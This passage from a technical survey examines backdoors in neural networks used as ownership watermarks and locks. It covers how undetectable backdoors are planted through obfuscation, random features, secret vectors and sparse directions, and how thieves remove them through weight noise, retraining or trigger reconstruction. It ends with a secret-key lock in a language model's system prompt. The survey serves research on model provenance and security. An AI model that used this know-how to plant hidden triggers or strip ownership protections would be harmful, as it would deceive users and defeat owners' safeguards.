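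If the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious, a refined method reduces the growth in error from a multiple of n to roughly n^(9/10), but requires some labelled examples. Another version handles polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points on a line, but its error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ.

No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the answer the user needs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removing the backdoor then has no real advantage over collecting examples and training from scratch.

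### The same methods remove an owner's mark

The definition of a mitigator does not depend on why somebody planted the backdoor. A watermarked model is an accurate model like any other, so a thief can run a global mitigator on it. If somebody else runs the same mitigator on an unmarked model, both results are within a negligible distance μ of the same canonical distribution. The probabilities that the two models pass any ownership test, including one that uses the secret signing key, therefore differ by at most 2μ, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the stolen model from the unmarked one.

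A local mitigator has a similar effect on numerical answers. Whatever response the owner planted, the cleaned answer is almost certain to be within δ of the canonical one. With the basic linear method, the designer of the supplied model can still shift the cleaned answer within that margin, but only by changing the model's answers to ordinary inputs, which a signature check does not do.

The argument applies to watermarks and tracing labels but not to the authentication lock. A mitigator needs an accurate model to start with, and the locked CIFAR-10 classifier is right only 9.91% of the time for people without a key. Customers with a key have an accurate model and could use a mitigator, but they have no lock to remove.

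For image classifiers, nobody has shown that the true labels have a suitable pattern, and photographs are not spread uniformly over all possible arrangements of pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader patterns suitable for removal are common in real data. The method is more realistic for a model that calculates a price or risk score from a few numbers by a nearly linear rule, if the inputs are spread evenly enough. But a thief can usually train such a model from a modest number of examples, and so has less reason to steal one. A thief with a stolen image classifier would do better to train an imitation of it. This loses some accuracy but removes a signature-based mark whatever pattern the labels follow.

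## When the thief holds the weights

A thief who has the model file can defeat a signature-based watermark by deleting the verifier and selector, leaving only the classifier. The classifier stays just as accurate, because the mark never affects ordinary answers.

Building the verifier out of neurons makes it less obvious, but a thief can still find and disable it. Its neurons connect to the classifier's only at the selector, so a program that traces connections can separate the two. If the owner adds false connections as camouflage, the thief can run ordinary images through the network and look for neurons that never activate. The verifier rejects all these images, so its last neuron stays at zero, and deleting that neuron disables the mark.

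Ngo and colleagues say their schemes strictly require black-box access, and they leave the white-box case to future work. An owner who expects the weights to leak needs a mark that is part of the model. Ideally, the mark would be unforgeable, meaning that nobody else can produce the evidence the owner shows a judge, and unremovable, meaning that removing it takes about as much work as training a new model.

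Cryptographic proofs usually deal with forgery. They limit what people can compute from a file, but not how they can alter it. Making the mark undetectable does not prevent its removal, since a thief can make small changes throughout a network without knowing where the mark is.

### Obfuscating the whole network

One way to hide a verifier is to obfuscate the program that contains it, turning it into a program that gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

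This guarantee does not automatically hide a backdoor, because a backdoored model and a clean one compute different functions. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove, but judged the guarantee too weak to make one undetectable to somebody with the model file.

Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by comparing the backdoored model with a clean model that has also gone through the obfuscator, and by adding a second check based on a pseudorandom generator (PRG). The PRG stretches a secret seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random to anyone without the seed. The backdoored circuit contains PRG(s\*), the output for the owner's seed s\*. It switches to the planted behavior only if the lowest bits of the input contain both a seed that produces this value and a valid signature on the remaining bits.

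The argument for undetectability starts from the clean circuit and reaches the backdoored one in two steps:

1. Add the two checks to the clean circuit, but replace PRG(s\*) with a truly random string of 2λ bits. The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the chance that any seed matches is at most 2^(−λ). The checks almost certainly never pass, the circuit computes the same function as before, and obfuscation hides the change.
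2. Replace the random string with PRG(s\*). The circuit now has a working backdoor, but noticing the replacement would mean telling the generator's output from random bits.

The signature covers all the high-order bits of the input, so nobody can reuse an exposed seed on a different input. Kalavasis and colleagues write that without obfuscation, an inspector could read the signing key in the network. But their formula contains only the public key, so obfuscation is needed to hide the check but not to prevent forgery.

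An owner could therefore show the mark many times without letting anyone imitate it. The first demonstration would still reveal that the mark exists, as it does with an attached verifier.

A thief can easily remove the backdoor even if the obfuscation is perfect, because this doesn't require understanding the obfuscated network. The thief can set the low-order bits of every input to zero, as with signatures hidden in pictures. Here this doesn't change any ordinary answers, because the circuit uses only the high-order bits when the checks fail.

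The method is also far from usable. The owner has to convert the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate it and convert the result back. Cryptographers have candidate obfuscators based on well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own "purely theoretical" and ask whether heuristic obfuscation or a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough.

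The method also extends to language models, with the seed hidden in the wording of a prompt. This version leaves out the signature, because text has no low-order bits that could hold one separately from the message. As a result, anyone who saw one triggered prompt could extract the seed and reuse it.

### Random features with a hidden key

Instead of hiding a verifier, an owner can hide a pattern in weights that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues did this for Random Fourier Features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. The network answers yes or no according to the sign of

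w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)),

where x is the input. The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, which flips the answer. The network contains no added check or selector for an inspector to find.

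The altered vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise except that they cluster in thin parallel layers at right angles to k, a pattern called Gaussian pancakes. Telling them from real noise without knowing k is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. If those problems are that hard, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has every weight and all the training data.

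The backdoor fails as an ownership mark after one use. The owner demonstrates it by submitting x and x + k, and anyone who sees both inputs can subtract one from the other to get k. That person can then trigger the backdoor on any input and make the same ownership claim. They can also easily remove the backdoor by subtracting from each gᵢ its component along k, so that adding k to an input no longer has any effect.

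Even an undisclosed key gives little evidence if the judge looks only at changed answers. Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in this network than the backdoor provides. A judge who has the weights could instead check that gᵢ·k is close to a half-integer for every i, though the judge would still learn k. Almost no clean network would have a vector k that passes this test. An efficient way to find one in marked networks would therefore reveal which networks are marked, contradicting undetectability.

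A thief can remove the mark without the key. The random vectors contain nothing learned from data, so the thief can draw new ones and fit a new last layer to the stolen model's outputs. Fitting that layer takes less compute than most other kinds of training.

### The 2026 implementation

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with the Python numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. Their main test used 64 input numbers, 1,200 random features and a key that changes ten of the inputs. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance.

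Under the original theorem, the key should reverse the classifier's answer almost every time. Collins and colleagues traced the gap to how far gᵢ·k could be from a half-integer. Their program used a tolerance of 10⁻¹, so the errors from 1,200 features could add up to more than the classifier's margin. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, the key reversed 99.8% or 99.9% of the answers, depending on how they sampled the vectors.

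The stricter tolerance makes the simplest sampling method very slow. That method draws ordinary random vectors and discards those that miss the tolerance, which could take 10 to 100 million draws for the larger keys the researchers tested. They derived a formula for drawing suitable vectors directly, so the program discards none.

Six statistical tests, three on the random vectors and three on the models' behavior, found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. The researchers found no growing difference when they varied the key size from 8% to 50% of the input.

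These results show that the construction needs no special cryptographic software. They provide little evidence about its security, since the largest model had only 128 inputs and the hardness proofs apply as the dimensions grow. A test designed to find the hidden layers might succeed at such small sizes. Collins and colleagues did not try one or test whether the backdoor survives further training. They also point out that a key holder adds the same vector each time they use the backdoor, so repeated use could expose it in a service's logs even if nobody can find it in the model.

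### A secret vector that the model barely notices

Bogdanov and colleagues hide a different kind of secret in a random first layer. Adding their secret vector z to an input changes every input number but has almost no effect on the output. The construction applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves A unchanged.
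- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer of this kind is a known way to shrink data because it approximately preserves the distances between inputs. The secret z is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x. The later layers don't stretch distances much, so the final outputs are also nearly the same.

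A single row with four weights shows what the secret looks like. If the weights are 1.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 1.01, the vector (1, −1, −1, −1) gives

1.3 + 0.4 − 0.7 − 1.01 = −0.01.

Anyone can try all 16 combinations of signs for four weights, but a row of 784 weights has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, and the same signs have to work for every row.

The problem is hard because the solution must use whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, linear algebra would quickly find an exact solution, because A has more columns than rows. With whole numbers, an efficient method that came anywhere near the owner's result would also solve the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

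The owner avoids the search by choosing z first and fitting the matrix to it. For each row, the owner picks a number b very close to zero, draws a Gaussian vector g and sets the row to

a = g + ((b − g·z)/n) z.

Since z·z = n, this gives a·z = b exactly. The owner then trains the rest of the network as usual.

### How well the secret hides and how much it gives

A marked matrix is slightly different from an honest random one. Some matrices have more suitable vectors z than others, and the owner's method produces those matrices more often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions is

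Õ(√(m/n)),

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling the two apart, even with unlimited computing time. The bound covers the complete description of the trained network, because the owner changes only how A is drawn.

They also give a simple test that comes close to this limit. The squares of all the entries in an honest matrix add up to mn on average. Fitting a row to z removes almost all of the row's component along z, so the average for a marked matrix is about mn − m. The sum varies randomly by about √(2mn), which gives the test an advantage proportional to √(m/n). This advantage shrinks as n/m grows, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

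The advantage of knowing z grows exponentially with n/m. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that adding z can cause. For a network with d layers, the strength is at least of the order of

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here α is the slope that each neuron applies to negative inputs, γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches distances, and ε is any small positive number.

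For example, suppose the first layer compresses the 150,528 numbers of a resized ImageNet picture to 388. Then n/m is also about 388, and 2³⁸⁸ is around 10¹¹⁷. Ten layers with α = 0.01 reduce this by a factor of 10²⁰, which still leaves an enormous advantage if γ is close to 1. The main term in the detection bound, √(m/n), is about 0.05.

### Proving who trained the model

Bogdanov and colleagues turn this advantage into a theorem about provenance, meaning who trained a model. The trainer produces the network together with a short proof, and anyone can run a public verification procedure. The theorem guarantees that:

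- the marked network is within the same distance, Õ(√(m/n)), of an honestly trained one;
- the verifier always accepts the trainer's proof;
- an efficient adversary who has the entire network, including all its weights, has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.

The proof is z itself. The verifier submits an input of all zeros and then z, and accepts the proof if the two outputs are close enough. This takes two queries and no access to the weights, but the service must return detailed numerical outputs rather than just a class label, because many unrelated inputs have the same label.

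The model under test must also meet the three conditions. An ordinary classifier may give almost identical scores to very different pictures, so two close outputs from it would prove nothing.

This version of the proof works only once, because anyone who receives z can present it as their own, including the suspect whose server receives the query. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer instead give a zero-knowledge proof of knowing a suitable z. The trainer could then give many proofs, and seeing them would not help anyone make a new one. They expect this to be fairly efficient because the statement being proved involves running the model on only two inputs.

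The reusable version is less convenient than the two-query test because the judge needs the model's weights, or a reliable commitment to them, to check the zero-knowledge proof. A remote service cannot evaluate z without receiving it, unless its operator agrees to a more complicated protocol. The reusable version is therefore more useful for a published model or a file seized in a dispute than for a rival's website.

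### The Fashion-MNIST test

To show that the three conditions allow useful learning, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. Training included a penalty to keep the later layers from distorting distances too much.

The network produced an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. It was not trained to output ten class scores directly, because reducing the embedding to ten numbers would break the second condition. A separate linear classifier using the embedding reached about 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%.

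They then added an enlarged version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. They had first made the pictures grayer to keep the pixel values within range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. The altered picture looked different from the original, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was.

The theorem guarantees very little at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is about 8, while √n · √m is 448, so the formula for strength gives less than 1 even before counting the later layers. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16, enough to identify a marked matrix 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

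Bogdanov and colleagues can make z work much better by choosing b even closer to zero, but then the statistical guarantee no longer applies. They think efficient tests might still fail to detect the mark, but leave the question open.

In a separate experiment, they planted a secret of this stronger kind in single random layers with 100 inputs and tried to find a competing vector. The table gives the length of Az divided by √n, so smaller numbers mean a better secret.

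| Outputs of the layer (m) | Planted secret | Best result of three search methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted secret was hundreds of millions of times better than anything the searches found. A fourth method, the LLL algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover the secret if b is too close to zero. The researchers tested it on up to 50 inputs to learn how small b could safely be. With more than 50 inputs, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for any b.

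### Unforgeable does not mean unremovable

The provenance theorem covers an adversary who tries to find a second proof for the network as published. A thief can change the network, and the theorem does not prove that the mark is hard to remove.

The mark should survive further training of the later layers, provided they still don't stretch distances much, because the first layer continues to make Az tiny. Changing the first layer is another matter. Suppose a thief adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to every entry of A. The noise changes the layer's output for an ordinary input by a fraction of about s. For the secret vector, it raises the length of Az divided by √n from almost zero to about s√m. The following estimates use the experimental layer with 100 inputs and ten outputs:

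| Change to the first layer | Length of Az divided by √n |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Rounding to float32 | about 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rounding to bfloat16 | about 0.005 |
| Noise of 1% of a typical weight | about 0.03 |

Adding 1% noise to the weights makes the owner's secret work no better than the best vector found without the secret, so a judge could no longer tell the owner from somebody who had run a search. The layer's output for ordinary inputs would change by only about 1%, which most classifiers should tolerate. Even rounding the weights to bfloat16, which many people do just to save memory, would remove nearly all the owner's advantage, although a judge with a carefully chosen threshold might still accept the proof.

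A thief can also plant a competing proof. They choose their own vector z′ of 1s and −1s and subtract from each row of A its component along z′, so that Az′ becomes zero. With 784 inputs, this changes each row by about 3.6% of its length. It also weakens the owner's z about as much as 3.6% noise would, because two random vectors of this kind usually overlap slightly. The thief's proof passes the two-query test, so the owner needs a dated record as well as z.

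### Sparse secrets in trained classifiers

The methods above require either an obfuscator or a random layer, which most modern image classifiers do not have. Two constructions from May 2026 work on standard architectures by changing the weights of layers near the output. Both build on a second backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. That backdoor makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting this extra variation is a sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe is infeasible to solve when the direction is sparse enough and the variation small enough.

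Choudhary and colleagues modify the fully connected layers at the end of a trained classifier. They first compute a faint pattern to serve as the trigger. In each of these layers, they select a few neurons and add random multiples of a secret sparse direction to their incoming weights. These changes carry the pattern's signal from layer to layer until it reaches the chosen class. They then add Gaussian noise to the altered weights to hide the changes.

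Proving this backdoor undetectable is difficult because the weights of a trained network don't follow a known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the marked model with a noisy, backdoor-free version of the original. If the correct class always outscores the others by more than the noise can change, the noisy version gives the same answers as the original and so counts as clean. They prove that telling these two models apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

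Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a trained model with added noise isn't a naturally occurring model. This matters for an attacker, because the client expects an ordinary trained network and might ask why the weights are so noisy. It matters less for an owner, who can add noise to every model they release, marked or not.

The researchers tested three architectures on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen class 99.5% of the time for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a Vision Transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing marked models from clean ones, where 0 is no better than guessing.

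The marked models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean baseline. A loss near the top of this range is serious for an owner. It also raises a question about the proof. If the noisy reference model gives the same answers as the original, anyone with enough labelled images could tell it from a marked model that is several points less accurate. Someone who receives only the marked model would not know what accuracy to expect, but the guarantee is supposed to hold against every efficient test.

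Using this backdoor as an ownership mark would bring back the disclosure problem. The trigger is one fixed pattern, so a judge or suspect who sees a picture with and without it can copy it onto other pictures. The theorem also doesn't rule out an outsider computing a different pattern with a similar effect. Further training weakened the backdoor in some tested models, but not reliably in all of them.

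### Directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use a direction that the network has learned on its own. To tell two classes apart, a network must have different internal activations for them. They train a simple linear classifier on the activations of a source class and a target class to find the direction that best separates the two, then keep only the direction's largest entries to make it sparse.

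They then increase the variation of the weights along this direction, using an additional linear layer placed just before the output during training. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so they merge the modified layer into the output layer afterwards. The finished network has its original architecture and differs from the clean model only in its output weights. Finally, they compute a pattern that, when added to a picture of the source class, pushes its activations toward the target class.

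Eggen and colleagues conjecture that nobody can detect this backdoor in practice but don't prove it. An inspector would have to compare the distributions of weights in clean and marked networks, and neither distribution is known. The method also assumes that the weights in the modified layer are nearly independent. This is only approximately true of trained networks, so the proof for random weights doesn't apply to them.

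They tested the method on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, using ordinary photographs and medical images, and report high success rates with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also tried to remove or expose the backdoor in five ways:

- deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retraining, a method known as fine-pruning;
- limiting the size of the weights;
- adding noise to the weights;
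- reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change that sends pictures to one class;
- reconstructing it with SmoothInv, which works from many noisy copies of one picture.

None of these neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable. Fine-pruning would probably disable an attached signature verifier at the first step.

This resistance comes from using a direction the classifier needs to separate the two classes, so damaging the direction also damages the classifier. But using such a direction makes the mark poor evidence of ownership. Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained classifier contains directions that can serve as backdoors, so a false claimant could look for one in an innocent developer's model and compute a trigger for it. The secret z of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, is unrelated to the classifier's task, so outsiders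 can't find it by studying what the network has learned, but a thief can destroy it with little effect on that task.

### The schemes compared

In the table, a mark is "undetectable" if someone who has the weights cannot detect it. A scheme is "reusable" if the owner can demonstrate the mark repeatedly without enabling others to imitate it. "Unremovable" does not cover training a new model to imitate the original's answers, which defeats marks that have no effect on ordinary answers.

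| Scheme | Undetectable | Unforgeable | Reusable | Unremovable | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signature verifier | No | Yes | Yes | No: delete the verifier | Yes |
| Obfuscated network with a signature check | Yes, among obfuscated networks | Yes | Yes | No: clear the low-order input bits | No |
| Random features | Yes, if lattice problems are hard | Only if the judge checks the weights | No | No: replace the random layer | Only for small, simple networks |
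| Secret vector in a compressing first layer | Yes, up to an advantage of Õ(√(m/n)) | Yes, for the unaltered network | Only with zero-knowledge proofs | Nothing proved; slight noise should be enough | Tested on a small embedding model |
| Sparse secret in a trained classifier | Yes, compared with a noisy clean model | Not proved | No | Not proved; further training has mixed effects | Yes, with a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points |
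| Direction the network has learned | Conjectured | No | No | Not proved; survived five defenses | Yes |

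## Trained triggers that do the same jobs

Most watermarks for neural networks involve no signature check. As Ngo and colleagues note, owners usually train the network to respond to a secret trigger by adding examples of the behavior to the training data. The network stores this behavior in the same weights that do its ordinary work, so there is no separate verifier for a thief to delete. But the owner has no proof that nobody else can make a working input, and further training can gradually erase the behavior.

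### The combined training loss

To plant a trained trigger, the owner trains the network on ordinary and triggered examples together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the goal as finding the weights θ that minimize

average of L(f(x), y) over ordinary examples + λ · average of L(f(x′), y′) over triggered examples.

Here f is the network with weights θ, x′ is an input that contains the trigger, and y′ is the response the owner wants. The loss L measures how far the network's output is from y′. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the score the network gives to the label y′, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The number λ sets how much the secret behavior counts compared with the ordinary task.

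A trigger can serve as a watermark or a lock, depending on the labels used in training. In a watermark, ordinary inputs keep their correct labels and triggered ones get odd labels. In a lock, triggered inputs get correct answers, and ordinary ones get wrong answers or refusals.

The result resembles the selector in a signature-based model, but a trained network learns only an approximation of that check from examples. This loss does not penalize the network for responding to inputs that are similar to the trigger but not identical.

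### How long trained watermarks last

Two of the researchers behind the signature-based watermark had also studied how trained ones hold up. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared five schemes on CIFAR-10:

- **Adi** is the original method of Adi and colleagues.
- **ROWBACK** uses adversarial examples as triggers and changes which layers it trains at each step, to spread the mark through the network.
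- **Certified** trains with many noisy copies of the weights, which guarantees that the mark survives weight changes up to a certain size.
- **EWE** makes the network use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary images, so that removing the mark damages the classifier.
- **APP** trains the mark to survive the most harmful small changes to the weights.

The researchers gave each network 200 triggers of one type: images with added noise, images with text on top, adversarial examples, or unrelated photographs of house numbers. They either labelled all 200 "airplane" or varied the labels. After planting the watermark, they trained each network for another 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 images not used in its earlier training.

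All five marks weakened, and no scheme was consistently best. ROWBACK weakened more than the others in most cases. Marks with a single label usually lasted longer than those with several, perhaps because the network has to store less.

Using a single label for every trigger gives weaker evidence, however. The thresholds calculated earlier for ownership tests assume random, independent labels. If an unmarked network classifies most pictures of house numbers as airplanes, it will match most of the trigger set. An owner who uses one label therefore has to compare the suspect network's score with those of several unmarked networks.

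### Bringing a weakened mark back

Ngo and colleagues found that an owner can sometimes restore a mark without showing the network any triggers. They trained the weakened networks for 30 rounds on the original training images, with correct labels. If the earlier fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each step, this retraining raised the trigger score for every scheme with noise, adversarial or unrelated triggers, in some cases back to 100%. Text triggers recovered less well, and some got worse.

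The explanation is that training first settled on weights that worked for both the ordinary images and the triggers. Gentle fine-tuning moves the weights slightly, and the original images pull them back toward the same place. After larger changes, the weights may settle somewhere else. In plots of the training path, most networks turned back toward weights with a lower error on the triggers.

The method would help in a dispute only if the owner could get the suspect's model retrained. The researchers suggest using the suspect's fine-tuning service, if there is one, or asking a neutral party to do the retraining. They argue that the test is fair because retraining raises the trigger score only in a network that already had the mark, but they report no experiment that retrains an unmarked network in the same way, which a judge would need to see.

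They also tried mixing original training images into a customer's fine-tuning data to prevent the mark from fading. This helped ResNet-18 with noise and unrelated triggers, and helped EWE most. It did not help the Vision Transformer, which in some cases lost the mark faster.

### Marks that survive imitation

A trained mark sometimes passes to an imitation of the model, which a signature check never does. Ngo and colleagues trained new networks of the same architecture on the marked networks' answers to the original training images. The table shows ResNet-18 with a single trigger label. Its second column gives the marked network's ordinary accuracy with unrelated triggers; a clean network's accuracy is 87.86%.

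| Scheme | Ordinary accuracy | Imitation's score, unrelated triggers | Imitation's score, noise triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 87.54% | 18.0% | 0% |
| ROWBACK | 85.56% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Certified | 87.40% | 30.5% | 0% |
| EWE | 82.11% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| APP | 87.85% | 40.5% | 0% |

EWE was the only scheme whose mark passed to the imitation with both types of trigger, and it lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. Vision Transformers gave higher scores, up to 96.5% for APP with unrelated triggers. The researchers do not report how often an unmarked network would label the same pictures "airplane", so part of these scores may be unrelated to the mark. Retraining on the original data did not strengthen the mark in an imitation, whose weights had differed from the original network's from the start.

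### Triggers that respond to near-copies

A thief can remove a trained mark without knowing the exact trigger. Because networks generalize, many patterns similar to the owner's also produce the planted label. The thief can search for one of these, then train the network to give correct answers when that pattern is present. This usually removes the response to the real trigger too.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, measure how far a trigger can change before it stops working. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the trigger and adjust the noise by the rule

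σ ← σ + η · (score of the planted label − highest score of any other label),

where η sets the step size. While the planted label is ahead, the noise grows. It stops growing when the planted label is level with its closest rival. A low final σ means that only very close copies of the trigger work.

Their method, SEW, lowers σ by also training the network on images that carry a noisy copy of the trigger but keep their correct labels, alongside ordinary images and images with the real trigger. Every 100 training steps, the program measures how much noise ordinary images tolerate and uses that amount for the copies, because copies too close to the original damage the mark itself. With noise fixed at 0.01, the real trigger worked only 53% of the time.

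The trigger was a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels, and the model was a VGG16 classifier for CIFAR-10. SEW reduced the noise tolerated in the trigger from 0.3569 to 0.0364. The patch has 108 numbers, so the region of working near-copies shrank by a factor of about (0.3569/0.0364)¹⁰⁸, or 10¹⁰⁷. Ordinary accuracy was 92.79%, compared with 93.16% for a clean network, and each training round took about 1.5% longer.

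Qiu and colleagues then ran three attacks that search for a substitute trigger and train the network to stop responding to it. The table shows how often the real trigger still worked afterwards. ISSBA gives every image its own invisible pattern, and EW embeds the watermark by exponentially weighting the network's parameters.

| Mark | Tolerated noise | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
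|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch without SEW | 0.3569 | 2.67% | 7.67% | 8.00% |
| Patch with SEW | 0.0364 | 98.67% | 97.67% | 98.33% |
| ISSBA | 0.0371 | 4.33% | 79.00% | 85.67% |
| Adi | 0.0663 | 14.67% | 76.33% | 97.00% |
| EW | 0.1138 | 88.67% | 62.67% | 97.67% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that SEW protects this patch, since the two networks differ only in the extra training examples. The other rows count against a general rule that low tolerance makes a mark hard to remove. ISSBA tolerates nearly as little noise as SEW, but Dehydra removed it almost completely. EW tolerates three times as much noise and survived Dehydra well.

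A precise trigger is also easier to block. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image, the SEW trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 15%. The same noise cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.97% to 62.56%, which would make a stolen model much less useful to a thief. The researchers did not test imitation, reasoning that a thief with the data and computing power for it would probably train their own model.

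SEW does not protect a trigger that the owner has disclosed. The patch is the same on every image, so anyone who receives one test image can cut out the patch and paste it onto others. An exact copy works no matter how little noise the network tolerates.

### Locking a classifier to a device

A trained lock makes the network itself depend on the trigger. This avoids the main weakness of Ngo and colleagues' authentication scheme, which is that the classifier computes the right answer for everyone and only a removable component disguises it.

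In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train on two versions of the data. Images with the trigger keep their correct labels, and images without it get a random wrong label. They use the combined loss given above, with λ raising the penalty on images without the trigger. The trigger is meant to come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing flaws give each chip a unique response, but in the experiments it is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

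A thief who has the file but not the chip can search for a substitute patch. Neural Cleanse restored only 31.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because it looks for a single target class and this lock has none. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a search suited to this kind of lock. It adjusts the pattern and position of a small patch until the network gives correct answers on labelled images. The upper half of the table shows that this search defeated the plain lock on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, but mostly failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

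| ResNet-18 trained on | Unlocked network | Lock, right trigger | Lock, no trigger | Lock, substitute found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain lock | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
| GTSRB, plain lock | 99.06% | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% |
| TinyImageNet, plain lock | 56.27% | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained lock | 94.23% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| GTSRB, noise-trained lock | 99.06% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
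| TinyImageNet, noise-trained lock | 56.27% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |

Training with heavy random noise stopped the search, as the lower half shows, but it also made the classifier much worse for authorized users. On TinyImageNet, the right trigger raised accuracy by only about six points.

The plain lock may also reveal the correct class through its scores, a weakness Yang and colleagues do not test. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, but the locked network is right only 6.02% of the time, so it has partly learned to avoid the correct class. A network that fitted its training labels perfectly would give each of the nine wrong classes a score of 1/9 and the correct class a score of zero. Anyone who saw all the scores could then find the correct class by picking the lowest.

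A variant designed to resist fine-tuning makes this more likely, because its training directly rewards the network for giving the correct class a low score. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary images, that version was still right less than 1% of the time without the trigger, and it must be recognizing the correct class to be wrong so reliably.

### What the certificate covers

Yang and colleagues call the noise-trained lock certifiable because it uses randomized smoothing, the defense described earlier, with a vote among the noisy copies in place of an average. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, the result cannot change unless somebody moves the image by a distance of at least

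R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, R is about 0.76. If the locked network gives a wrong answer to an image, no patch that changes the image by less than R can correct it.

This guarantee is real, but it may not cover every locked image. The formula gives a positive distance only when one class wins more than half the votes, and the lock's training on random labels tends to spread the votes across many classes. Yang and colleagues report how well their search performed, but not the values of R.

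The certificate also cannot rule out a substitute as large as the real trigger. To turn a wrong answer into a right one, the real trigger must move the image by at least R, and a different patch of that size might also correct the answer.

The certificate also does not cover changes to the weights. It applies to one fixed network with the voting step in place, and a thief who has the file can skip the vote or train the network further. It also gives no protection against somebody who copies the patch from an authorized device, because the nine pixels that reach the network can be copied even if the chip cannot be cloned.

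### A key for part of a language model's knowledge

A language model can have a lock that covers only some subjects. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers medical questions for doctors and refuses them for everyone else. The key is a string of ten random tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. An authorized user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different keys.

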